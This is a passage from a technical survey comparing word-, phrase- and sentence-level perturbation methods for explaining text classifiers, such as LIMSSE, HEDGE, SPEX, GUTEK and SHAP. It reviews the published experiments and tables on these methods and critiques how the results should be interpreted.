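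The effect of shuffling can also depend on the task, even for the same model. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the words in reasoning models' own written reasoning, gave it back to them and had them state the answer immediately. OLMo-3.1-32B's accuracy barely changed on competition mathematics, from 78.0% to 77.7%, but fell from 55.9% to 0.3% on programming problems. The mathematical reasoning usually contains the final number, which a model can find even when the words are out of order, whereas a program depends on the order of its parts. Hiding all the digits in the mathematical reasoning reduced accuracy to zero. Shuffling subword tokens instead of words left the three models with only 1% to 16% accuracy in mathematics, so whole words were the smallest units that could be shuffled there without a large loss of accuracy.

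Moving tokens only a few places does much less harm. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (Han and Ji, 2025) reports a question-answering test in which moving 5% of the tokens by up to five places lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 42.3%, and moving half of them lowered it to 37.4%. The paper traces this tolerance to attention, where a token's relevance score is close to the sum of one part for its distance and another for its content. The model can therefore still recognize relevant content when the distance is wrong. This suggests that when an explanation program deletes a word, shifting the later words does less harm than losing the word itself.

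A model can give the same answer after the words in its input are shuffled, even when its internal representation changes a great deal. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly two models represent the same sentences and found a similarity of 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when it received scrambled words. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, so the effect of order builds up as the layers combine words.

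Neighboring words seem to carry much of the information about order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) had language models restore scrambled expressions to their original order. Of the expressions they could explain well when intact, the models restored 18% when the scrambling kept no neighbors together, 29% when it kept one pair, and 40% when it kept two. Deleting single words breaks up such pairs, and the next method avoids this by keeping only unbroken stretches of text.

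### LIMSSE and short substrings

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, argued that LIME's bag-of-words sampling doesn't suit networks that respond to word order. Their alternative, LIMSSE, gives the classifier only a substring of the text, with a random starting point and a random length of one to six words. After 3,000 such samples, it fits a linear surrogate with one coefficient per word position.

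Every sample is thus a run of consecutive words from the original text, in their original order. A text of 100 words has only 585 substrings of up to six words, so 3,000 samples can cover most of them. But each sample lacks at least 94 of the 100 words, so the scores describe how the classifier treats short fragments, which may differ from how it treats the same words in the full text.

One of Poerner and colleagues' two tests of LIMSSE used hybrid documents, which they made by mixing sentences from different documents and joining them ten at a time. The classifier assigned each hybrid document to a class. An explanation method scored a hit if its highest-scoring word came from a document whose true class matched that prediction. This test requires no human judgment about which words are important, and each sentence stays grammatical.

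The second test used subject-verb agreement. A network read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. An explanation counted as a hit if its top-ranked word was the subject.

The table gives hit rates as ranges over the recurrent and convolutional networks tested, both older designs. The agreement figures cover only correct predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the network instead of altering the text.

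| Method | Mixed Yelp reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 91–94% | 83–89% | 62–67% |
| LRP | 84–92% | 79–89% | 86–91% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 61–87% | 54–82% | 79–81% |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 70–92% | 77–84% | 66–80% |
| Choosing a random word | 66–70% | 19–22% | 27% |
| Choosing the last word before the verb | – | – | 66–67% |

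LIMSSE did very well on the mixed documents but no better on agreement than always choosing the last word. Topic and sentiment often depend on a few neighboring words that can fit in a six-word substring, but a subject can be much farther from its verb. In one test sentence, "detailed information" is followed by a long description that mentions a "return" and a "religion" before the verb "is". No six-word substring contains both "information" and the end of the description. The network also predicts a singular verb when it receives only the words around "religion", so LIMSSE highlighted "religion" although it isn't the subject. It highlighted every other singular noun in the sentence too.

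These results support using substrings for local clues, but they don't show that substrings work better than bag-of-words sampling, because Poerner and colleagues didn't compare them with the original LIME. They also didn't test a transformer.

The surrogate's target also had a large effect. When LIMSSE received only the predicted class for each substring, its hit rate on Yelp reviews was 78% to 84%. For the rates in the table, it received the classifier's numerical class scores, which also show how strong the evidence in each substring is.

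### Deleting several neighboring words

The deletion rows in the table come from n-gram omission, where an n-gram is a sequence of *n* neighboring words. To score a word with *n* = 3, the program deletes each three-word sequence that contains it, one at a time, and averages the changes in output. With *n* = 1, this is leave-one-out.

Longer deletions helped with mixed documents. On Yelp reviews, deleting seven words instead of one raised the hit rate for every network, for example from 79% to 92% for one recurrent network. If a sentence praises a restaurant twice, deleting seven words is more likely to remove both words of praise.

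But longer deletions also make the scores of neighboring words harder to tell apart. With *n* = 7, two neighboring words share six of their seven deleted sequences, so their scores can differ only through the one sequence each doesn't share. This probably explains why the hit rate on agreement fell for all four networks, since that test requires picking out one exact word. N-gram omission still scores individual words even though it deletes phrases, and its scores don't show whether the words had a joint effect.

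### OrdShap and the effect of a word's place

None of these methods moves a word, so they can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. *OrdShap* (Hill et al., 2025) separates the two by reordering units as well as removing them. It puts a unit in a given position, shuffles the others, and computes the unit's Shapley value in the new sequence. It does this for every unit in every position, and averages the values for each pairing over many shuffles.

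The result is a table with one row per unit and one column per place. OrdShap summarizes each row with two numbers. The value importance is the row's average, which measures how much the unit contributes regardless of its place. The position importance is the slope of a straight line fitted to the row, which is positive if the unit contributes more in later places.

Hill and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which someone draws items one after another. Items drawn before a bag are lost. After a bag, a hat is worth 3 points and a pair of gloves is worth 2. In the sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove, all the hats come too early and the gloves don't make a pair, so the total is 0. Removing items can't change that, so every ordinary Shapley value is 0.

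Now consider a hat in place *ℓ*. The bag is equally likely to be in any of the other five places, so it comes earlier with probability (*ℓ* − 1)/5. When the Shapley calculation adds the hat, the bag is already among the included items half of the time. The hat's average contribution is therefore

$$3\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell-1}{5}=0.3(\ell-1).$$

The bag contributes by making later hats count. There are three hats, each already included half of the time and each later than the bag with probability (6 − *ℓ*)/5, which gives

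$$3\cdot 3\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6-\ell}{5}=0.9(6-\ell).$$

| Item | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hats and the bag matter, but their places in this sequence hide it. (The paper's text assigns the strongly negative slope to the hat. Under its own rules, that slope belongs to the bag, which is worth less the later it comes.)

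The language experiment used 200 movie reviews and a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, with sentences as units. Moving sentences according to OrdShap's position scores barely changed the classifier's output, so sentence order seems to have little effect on it. In tests that kept or removed the highest-scoring sentences and then reordered the text, OrdShap and Kernel SHAP performed almost equally. OrdShap did slightly better when keeping sentences (0.866 to 0.863, higher is better) and slightly worse when removing them (0.779 to 0.766, lower is better). OrdShap had clearer advantages on hospital records, where the units are tests and medications whose timing can affect the prediction.

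These experiments don't show how OrdShap would perform with words as units. Reordered sentences still form a readable review, but reordered words are much less like the text the classifier learned from. OrdShap also measures the effect of a unit's place in the whole sequence, whereas "not good" is negative because the two words are adjacent. Suppose "not" matters only directly before "good". If the other words are arranged at random, "good" is equally likely to follow "not" wherever "not" is placed, except at the end. In a long text, the position importance of "not" would therefore be close to zero, even though its place next to "good" is decisive. Hill and colleagues allow for sequences in which some units must stay together, so an analyst could move "not good" as one piece.

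### The joint effect of "not good"

In the earlier example, the probability of "positive" was 0.5 for an empty text, 0.3 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". If the effects of the two words simply added up, "not good" would get 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. The actual output is 0.1, so the interaction between the words is −0.6. In general, the interaction between two units *a* and *b* is

$$f(a,b)-f(a)-f(b)+f(\text{empty}).$$

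An analyst can treat the pair as one phrase, or keep the words separate and give their interaction its own score. The first option requires a way to decide which words form a phrase.

### HEDGE and top-down splitting

HEDGE, introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020), finds phrases by repeatedly cutting a text where the interaction between the two parts is weakest. It starts with the whole text as a single unit. At each step, it calculates the interaction between the two parts that each possible cut would create, then makes the cut with the lowest interaction. It stops when only single words remain, so a sentence of 20 words requires 19 cuts. To save time, it considers only a few neighboring units when it calculates an interaction. It replaces missing words with a padding token.

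If the text is "not good overall" and "overall" has no effect on the classifier above, the predicted class is "negative". HEDGE works with the predicted class, so the four outputs become 0.5 for an empty text, 0.7 for "not", 0.1 for "good" and 0.9 for "not good".

1. Cutting after "not" would separate parts with an interaction of 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Cutting after "good" would separate parts with an interaction of 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. HEDGE makes the second cut.
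2. The only remaining cut divides "not good" into "not" and "good".

HEDGE then scores every unit it produced. It runs the classifier on each unit alone and subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the predicted class. "Not good" scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, "not" scores 0.4, "overall" scores 0 and "good" scores −0.8. The full hierarchy thus shows that "good" counts against the negative prediction by itself but is part of the strongest evidence for it. In the paper's example, "a waste of good performance", the highest-scoring unit is "waste of good".

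Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE with other methods by deleting the highest-scoring words from each text and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table shows the average fall on SST, a set of movie-review sentences, for two older kinds of network (LSTM and CNN) and BERT.

| Method | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 |
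| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 |

HEDGE came first each time, but by small margins. This test doesn't evaluate HEDGE's phrases, because it uses only the scores of single words, which depend on the classifier's output for each word alone and not on where HEDGE split the text. Chen and colleagues define a cohesion score that tests phrases more directly. They shuffle the words within a phrase and measure how much the prediction changes, which shows whether the classifier responds to the phrase as a sequence.

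LIME was competitive on the two older networks but far behind on BERT. The same happened on full-length IMDB reviews, where LIME beat leave-one-out for the LSTM (0.764 to 0.630) but fell far behind it for BERT (0.060 to 0.335). The experiment doesn't show why. Merging repeated words is unlikely to explain the SST result, because SST texts are single sentences that repeat few words. The heavy deletion in LIME's samples is a more plausible cause, but confirming it would require a test that varies the amount of deletion.

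HEDGE can only form phrases from neighboring words. In "neither the plot nor the acting", it can't join "neither" and "nor" without including the words between them. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build phrase hierarchies, lists this as a limitation. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) drops the restriction, but its method needs about *n*² attribution scores for a text of *n* words, or 400 for a sentence of 20. This takes a great deal of computation if each score requires its own round of LIME sampling.

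### What changes when the phrase boundaries move

A phrase unit preserves the order and adjacency of the words inside it. If "not good" is one unit, no altered text can contain "good" without its "not". The earlier problems remain between phrases, because removing a phrase still puts words side by side that were apart in the original text.

The scores depend on where the boundaries fall. The example "not good overall" has two possible divisions into two units. With the original probabilities of "positive", their Shapley values are:

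| Division | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| not / good overall | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| not good / overall | −0.4 | 0 |

Both rows use the same classifier and text, and the scores in each row add up to −0.4. But "good" belongs to a unit that favors "positive" in the first row and to one that opposes "positive" in the second. Both rows are calculated correctly, so a phrase-level explanation needs to include how the program chose the phrases. The program can choose them based on the classifier's behavior, as HEDGE does, or based on grammar.

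The two approaches can disagree. For example, "waste of good" is not a grammatical phrase, because "good" belongs with "performance". Boundaries based on the classifier can reveal that it combines words oddly. Grammatical boundaries are the same for every classifier, which makes explanations easier to compare.

### Scoring interactions between words

SPEX, the method by Kang and colleagues, doesn't need phrase boundaries, because it can score a group of words whether or not they are neighbors. Just 20 words form more than a million possible groups, so SPEX assumes that only a few have a substantial effect and searches for those.

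It does this with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the classifier's output as a sum of separate effects. For "not good", let *s* be +1 if a word is present and −1 if it is absent. The four outputs then fit the formula

$$f=0.45-0.25\,s_{\text{not}}+0.05\,s_{\text{good}}-0.15\,s_{\text{not}}s_{\text{good}}$$

exactly. For instance, with both words present it gives 0.45 − 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.1. The size of the last term, 0.15, is the error that the linear surrogate made on each of these texts.

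The interaction of −0.6 calculated earlier describes the same effect in a different form. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier version because it is less sensitive to small errors in the outputs. The −0.6 comes from adding and subtracting four outputs, so errors of up to 0.01 in each could change it by up to 0.04. The Fourier value of −0.15 is a quarter of that, so its error can't exceed 0.01. For a group of five words, the interaction combines 32 outputs and its error could reach 0.32, while the Fourier version's error still can't exceed 0.01.

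SPEX has made interaction scores possible for much longer texts. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor designed to need fewer runs of the model, reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, while an earlier framework for computing several kinds of interaction score couldn't handle more than about 20. A limit of 1,000 units is enough to use single words in many documents and sentences in very long ones.

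Interaction scores still don't measure word order. The score for "not" and "good" depends only on whether both words are present, and SPEX, like LIME, always keeps them in their original order. A large interaction could come from a classifier that recognizes the phrase "not good" or from one that reacts to the two words anywhere in a text. Swapping the words and rerunning the classifier can help distinguish these cases. If "good not" gets the same output as "not good", the classifier is probably responding to the pair regardless of order.

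## Controlled comparisons of word removal and sentence removal

Sentences seem a safer unit than words for a transformer because removing one leaves the others complete, but a classifier may cope well with the broken text that word removal leaves. Several experiments have therefore compared the two units on the same classifiers and texts.

### How far removal takes a text from normal text

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, took 10,000 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. They made two altered copies of each passage, one with a random sentence removed and one with the same number of words removed from random positions. For each version, they recorded BERT's embedding of the start token, which is the list of numbers that represents that token.

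To compare the embeddings of the altered and original passages, they used the Wasserstein distance,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

*P* and *Q* are the two sets of embeddings, and *π* pairs the points in one with the points in the other. The formula gives the average distance between paired points for the pairing that makes this average smallest. The distance from the original passages was 8.6 after removing scattered words and 4.1 after removing a sentence. Since both copies lost the same amount of text, the difference comes from where the missing words were.

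Rychener and colleagues conclude that texts with one sentence removed still count as normal text, on which a classifier should keep its usual accuracy. The distance of 4.1 doesn't establish this. Both sets contain versions of the same passages, so the distance between the sets can't exceed the average distance between a passage and its altered copy. A small value may only mean that removing a sentence barely changed the embeddings. The distance between two separate sets of unaltered passages would have been a useful baseline.

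In their other experiment, they deleted either five words or one sentence and trained a detector to tell the altered texts from the originals by their embeddings. The table gives the range of the detector's accuracy across Wikipedia passages, newspaper articles, Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model that produced the embeddings | Five words deleted | One sentence deleted |
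|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79–81% | 57–59% |
| DistilBERT | 78–79% | 56–57% |
| RoBERTa | 86–87% | 70–76% |
| ELECTRA | 91–92% | 60–61% |

The Wikipedia passages average 138 words in about five sentences, or about 27 words per sentence. Removing five scattered words was therefore easier to detect than removing a whole sentence, even though the sentence has more than five times as many words.

RoBERTa is the exception, because the detector often identified a missing sentence too. Pretraining alone can't explain this. Unlike BERT, RoBERTa wasn't trained to judge whether one passage follows another, but neither was ELECTRA, whose result is close to BERT's. Rychener and colleagues leave the question open.

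The detector shows that deletion leaves a trace in the embedding. It doesn't show that a classifier's prediction depends on that trace.

### Missing words and the classifier's accuracy

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on predictions directly. They trained BERT classifiers on movie-review sentences (SST), pairs of sentences (e-SNLI) and questions about a paragraph (MultiRC), and then altered the test texts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost.

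| Alteration | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced with BERT's suggestions | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| LIME's samples, with about half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one token does little harm, especially in MultiRC, where a text averages 299 tokens. LIME's samples do much more, lowering accuracy on MultiRC from 69.1% to about 51%, barely better than guessing between "true" and "false". Some of this loss is legitimate, because half of the evidence is gone, but the damage clearly depends on how much a method deletes as well as on the unit. LIME has the problem that Rychener and colleagues describe, while leave-one-out with single words largely avoids it.

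*Double Trouble* mainly tested whether more realistic altered texts give better scores. Input marginalization hides a word, uses BERT to generate replacements, and averages the classifier's outputs over them, weighted by each replacement's probability. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that this method works better than deleting one word at a time.

One of their tests deletes the top-scoring words from the training and test texts and retrains the classifier. Lower accuracy after retraining indicates better scores. With a tenth of the words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for scores from plain deletion, 76.2% for input marginalization and 89.2% for random scores. When they deleted more words, the difference between plain deletion and input marginalization was not significant. Scores from plain deletion also matched the words people had marked as important more closely than scores from input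 marginalization did.

Predictable words explain much of this result. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when the word is hidden. The replacement is almost always "hot", so the text rarely changes and the score is close to zero for any classifier. The score stayed close to zero when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer three times. BERT's top suggestion was the original word in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset.

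Realistic replacements did help LIME, which removes many words at once. When Pham and colleagues deleted the top-scoring words and retrained the classifier, accuracy was 1.5 to 6.6 points lower if LIME had chosen those words using BERT's replacements than if ordinary LIME had chosen them. The replacements didn't improve agreement with the words people marked. The retraining result supports the suspicion that heavy deletion distorts LIME's scores.

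*Double Trouble* also compared plain deletion with input marginalization on movie reviews, and each method did better on the test that altered texts the same way it did. Plain deletion did better on the standard deletion test, which involves no retraining (0.424 to 0.473, lower is better). Input marginalization did better when the test replaced the top-scoring words with BERT's suggestions instead of deleting them (0.492 to 0.507). A test that removes whole sentences may likewise favor scores obtained by removing whole sentences.

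### The drift toward one answer in newer models

Other current models also drifted toward one answer, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% to 99% of the items in three test sets, and the share of MNLI items that received GPT-4o's most frequent answer rose from 38% to 65%.

To separate this drift from lost information, they took each answer's score, subtracted that answer's average over all items altered in the same way, and then chose the highest-scoring answer. This reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on MNLI from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from a shift toward one answer.

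Such a drift can distort sentence scores that are sums of word scores. Suppose each missing word lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.001, whichever word it is. A linear surrogate then adds 0.001 to every word's score, so a sentence of 30 words gains 0.03 and one of five words gains 0.005, which makes long sentences look more important. Removing whole sentences instead causes the same error if the drift depends on the amount of missing text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't remove sentences, so their results don't show which unit causes less drift.

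### GUTEK and the QUACKIE benchmark

Testing whether an explanation finds the important part of a text requires knowing which part that is. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) uses a task whose definition identifies the most important sentence. The model classifies whether a passage answers a given question. If it does, the sentence containing the answer should be the most important one, because the passage no longer answers the question without it.

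They checked this on SQuAD with two classifiers, one based on RoBERTa and one on ALBERT. Deleting the answer sentence lowered the probability of "answerable" by 0.62 and 0.70 on average. Deleting everything else lowered it by only 0.03 and 0.04.

The main measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of sentences in both the explanation and the correct answer, divided by the number in either. When a method selects one sentence, the IoU is 1 if that sentence is correct and 0 if it is not, so the average IoU is the percentage of correct selections.

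Rychener and colleagues used this benchmark to test GUTEK, their own sentence-based method. It works in three steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences.
2. It makes the altered texts with the fewest missing sentences, starting with single deletions and then moving on to pairs.
3. It fits a linear surrogate with one coefficient per sentence, giving all altered texts equal weight.

LIME and SHAP scored words, and Rychener and colleagues added up the scores in each sentence. The table also includes a gradient method, which scores tokens without removing anything.

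| Method | Samples | Hits, RoBERTa classifier | Hits, ALBERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.55% | 90.53% |
| LIME | 10 | 37.70% | 38.47% |
| LIME | 100 | 58.04% | 69.90% |
| SHAP | 100 | 54.85% | 65.92% |
| Gradients | – | 74.74% | 91.12% |
| Random order | – | 24.64% | 25.38% |

With ten samples, GUTEK found the answer sentence more than twice as often as LIME. Rychener and colleagues say this is because GUTEK's altered texts are more natural and there are far fewer possible ones.

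### What else differs between GUTEK and LIME

The benchmark suits sentence removal unusually well. The correct answer is always one whole sentence, and the surest way to find it is to delete each sentence in turn and see which deletion makes the probability drop sharply. GUTEK starts with these deletions, and Rychener and colleagues used the same method to confirm the correct answers.

Choosing sentences was reasonable because the words around an answer matter too. If a passage says that the capital of France is Paris, the word "Paris" alone doesn't show that the passage answers a question about the capital. But the benchmark cannot test whether an explanation finds the right words within the sentence, because a method that gives a high score to an irrelevant word in that sentence still receives the full score.

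The number of samples also put LIME at a disadvantage. GUTEK estimated about five coefficients from ten outputs. LIME had to estimate more than a hundred from ten outputs, which many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. The version of LIME in the benchmark used a penalty that generally leaves no more nonzero scores than there are samples, so most words got a score of zero. To match GUTEK's two samples per coefficient, LIME would need about 275 samples.

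Rychener and colleagues estimated that running LIME on the benchmark with its default number of samples would take close to 200 days on their hardware. LIME's hit rate rose by 20 and 31 points between 10 and 100 samples, so it was still far from stable. GUTEK also beat LIME on a random subset of the passages when LIME used 1,000 samples, so having too few samples probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

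The two methods also delete very different amounts of text. By the survival formula from the analysis of LIME, a 27-word answer sentence in a 138-word passage stays complete in about 3% of LIME's samples if no word repeats, so the chance that none of ten samples contains the complete sentence is about three in four. For a passage of five sentences, GUTEK keeps the answer sentence in about seven of its ten samples. LIME's samples can still be useful, since a classifier may need only a few words of the sentence.

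A method that scores small units can still find the right sentence. The gradient method scored individual tokens, and its hit rate for the ALBERT classifier was 91.12%, slightly above GUTEK's. LIME's low hit rate for ALBERT must therefore come largely from how it estimates its scores. For the RoBERTa classifier, however, the gradient method's hit rate was 14 points below GUTEK's.

Sentence removal can also suffer from too few samples. The Reddit posts in the benchmark average almost nine sentences, so ten samples are barely enough to remove each sentence once on its own. With ten samples, GUTEK's hit rate on these posts for the RoBERTa classifier was 71.62%, and it rose to 80.62% with 100 samples.

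An experiment could isolate the effect of the text unit by running LIME's random sampling on sentences and GUTEK's small deletions on words. Comparing all four combinations of sampling method and unit, with the same number of samples per coefficient, would show how much of the 51-point gap comes from removing sentences instead of words.

### Tests with retrained, untrained and repeated models

Explanations can also be tested without a known correct answer. Two classifiers that make the same predictions should get similar explanations, and a classifier with random parameters should get a different one. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested token scores against both expectations in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*.

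The initialization test used two classifiers trained on the same data from the same pretrained transformer, differing only in the random starting values of the layers added on top. The untrained-model test replaced the parameters of those added layers in a trained classifier with random values. Its name is slightly misleading because the transformer underneath kept its parameters.

They compared the top-scoring quarter of the tokens in each pair of explanations using the Jaccard index,

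$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For SHAP scores, it averaged 0.65 between two trained classifiers and 0.29 between a trained and an untrained one. For a simple gradient method, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69, so its explanations were no more similar for two trained classifiers than for a trained and an untrained one.

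In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues repeated both tests with sentences as units. SHAP removed each sentence whole. They added a third test, in which they ran SHAP ten times on the same text and classifier and compared the results. The table shows the median Jaccard index for sentences minus that for tokens, multiplied by 100. Each cell lists the values for BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa in that order.

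| Data and average length | Two trained classifiers (higher is better) | Trained and untrained (lower is better) | Repeated runs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 10 sentences | +20, +5, +14, +22 | −17, +14, −16, −11 | +62, +67, +65, +64 |
| Medical abstracts, 8 sentences | +15, +11, +9, +17 | −5, +2, −14, −17 | +65, +25, +63, +63 |
| Wikipedia articles, 117 sentences | −25, −19, −25, −4 | −23, −16, −44, −6 | +12, +35, +36, +36 |

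In most comparisons, sentence explanations agreed more across trained classifiers than token explanations did. With BERT on movie reviews, the top quarter of the sentences was identical for the two trained classifiers in 53% of the texts, while the top quarter of the tokens was never identical. But on Wikipedia articles, where the task is to recognize a promotional tone, token explanations agreed more for all four models.

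### How much agreement chance produces

The Jaccard index behaves differently for few units than for many. Suppose that two explanations consist of random numbers. If a text has *n* units and each explanation selects *k* of them, the probability that they share exactly *m* units is

$$\frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{n-k}{k-m}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For a text of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences:

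| Shared sentences | Probability | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15/28, or 54% | 0 |
| 1 | 12/28, or 43% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1/28, or 4% | 1 |

The median is 0 because more than half of the random pairs share nothing. For 200 tokens, the top quarter is 50 tokens, and two random selections share 12.5 on average. If they share 12, the index is 12/88, so the median is about 0.14. The chance that they share none is less than one in a million.

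Random scores would therefore put sentences 14 points below tokens, which counts in favor of sentences in the untrained-model test. For medical abstracts, which average eight sentences, the differences range from −17 to +2 points. The number of units alone could account for most of these differences.

Another weakness of these medical results is that the untrained DistilBERT agreed with the trained one on only 2% of the predictions. If the comparison covers only texts with the same prediction, as in the earlier study, it uses very few texts. If it covers all texts, most pairs of explanations explain predictions of different classes.

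For movie reviews, the chance level depends on how the program rounds 2.5, which is a quarter of ten sentences. The chance median is 0 if the program selects two sentences and 0.20 if it selects three, which is higher than for tokens. Zafar and colleagues report that the trained and untrained BERT shared none of their top sentences in 49% of the reviews, compared with 8% for tokens. Random scores would give 62% with two sentences selected and 29% with three, so the 49% is no evidence that sentence scores respond to training.

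Wikipedia articles have enough sentences for the chance median to be about 0.14 with either unit, so the number of units can't explain why sentence explanations agreed less than word explanations between trained and untrained classifiers. But sentence explanations also agreed less between two trained classifiers, and for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa the drop was about the same. Switching to sentences helps distinguish a trained classifier from an untrained one only if the gap between the two kinds of agreement widens, and it clearly widened only for DistilBERT. Random numbers would do well on the untrained-model test, so a good result on it means little without the initialization test.

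### Agreement between trained classifiers

Chance is much less likely to explain the positive results of the initialization test. With so few units, chance tends to lower the sentence median, yet sentences scored higher than tokens on both movie reviews and medical abstracts. Two random selections of two sentences out of ten would be identical in 1 of 45 cases, and two selections of three in 1 of 120. The observed selections were identical in 53% of cases, so the two classifiers often assigned high scores to the same sentences.

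The size of the advantage over tokens is less certain, because the index can take only a few values when the sets are small. Suppose each unit in the top quarter for one classifier has a 79% chance of being in the top quarter for the other. With many tokens in each set, the index is about 0.79/(2 − 0.79), or 0.65. With two sentences in each set, both match in 62% of texts, so the median index is 1. With three, all match in only 49% of texts, and the median falls to 0.5. The same rate of agreement can therefore appear as a gain of 35 points over tokens or a loss of 15. Comparing the average share of matching units, after subtracting the share expected by chance, would avoid this problem.

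Sentence scores may also agree more across classifiers because a sentence combines words that carry similar information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes ten variants of DistilBERT by adding small random changes to its attention parameters, then ranks tokens by the attention they receive in each variant. Of 59 pairs of neighboring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. "Extremely" and "poor" changed order in half of them. If one classifier relies more on "extremely" and another on "poor", their token scores differ, but the score of the whole sentence may stay the same. The experiment measured attention, so it only suggests what might happen when words or sentences are removed.

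This kind of stability comes with a loss of detail. If the whole text were one unit, any two explanations would agree perfectly but wouldn't show which parts of the text affected the classification. Agreement between classifiers therefore can't determine the best unit without a separate measure of how precisely the scores locate an effect.

The choice of explanation method matters even when the text unit stays the same. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares token scores across ten BERT classifiers trained from different random starting values. Scores from a method that tracks how the layers combine tokens varied less across the ten classifiers than scores from gradient methods.

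### Why repeated runs favor sentences

Rerunning SHAP on the same text and classifier gives the clearest result because only the random samples change. Zafar and colleagues used 2,048 samples plus two per unit. That many samples can cover most or all of the presence vectors for a text of eight to ten sentences, but a text of 200 tokens has about 10<sup>60</sup> presence vectors.

The token scores were unstable on movie reviews. The gain there was at least 62 points and the index for sentences cannot exceed 100, so the index for tokens was at most 38 in at least half of the reviews. An index of 38 means that only 55% of the top tokens reappeared in another run. On Wikipedia articles, which have many more sentences to score, the gain was only 12 to 36 points.

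Sampling noise can also affect the comparison of two trained classifiers. If token scores change between two runs on the same classifier, a difference in scores between two classifiers may come from sampling rather than from their training. Using the same random samples for both classifiers, or enough samples for repeated runs to agree, would reduce this problem.

### Indirect scoring as a control

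Zafar and colleagues ran the same tests with indirect scoring, in which SHAP still removes single tokens and the analyst adds up their scores by sentence. This changes only the units that receive scores, whereas direct scoring also changes the altered texts, so comparing the two sets of results can separate these effects. The table has the same layout as the one for direct scoring.

| Data | Two trained classifiers (higher is better) | Trained and untrained (lower is better) | Repeated runs (higher is better) |
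|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | +17, −3, +10, +17 | −8, +13, −5, −12 | −5, 0, −2, −3 |
| Medical abstracts | +14, −5, +9, +15 | −5, −2, +4, −10 | −2, −1, +13, +13 |
| Wikipedia articles | +5, −12, +5, −3 | −9, −12, −10, −3 | −17, −6, −11, +8 |

When sentence scores are computed by summing token scores, they lose almost all of their advantage in stability across repeated runs. Each total includes the errors of two dozen noisy token scores, so it remains unstable. Sentence scores were more stable only when SHAP removed whole sentences and had far fewer scores to estimate.

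Agreement between trained classifiers shows a different pattern. For BERT on movie reviews, this agreement was 20 points higher for sentences than for tokens with direct scoring and 17 points higher with indirect scoring, so most of the advantage came from grouping the scores, not from removing whole sentences. For RoBERTa, however, the smaller advantage on both movie reviews and medical abstracts disappeared with indirect scoring.

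Rychener and colleagues suggested that sentence explanations in this study are more robust because the altered texts stay closer to normal text, and that they vary less between runs because there are fewer possible altered texts. The repeated runs support the second part. The initialization test gives little support to the first part, because indirect scoring still broke up sentences but kept most of the advantage for three of the four models on both datasets.

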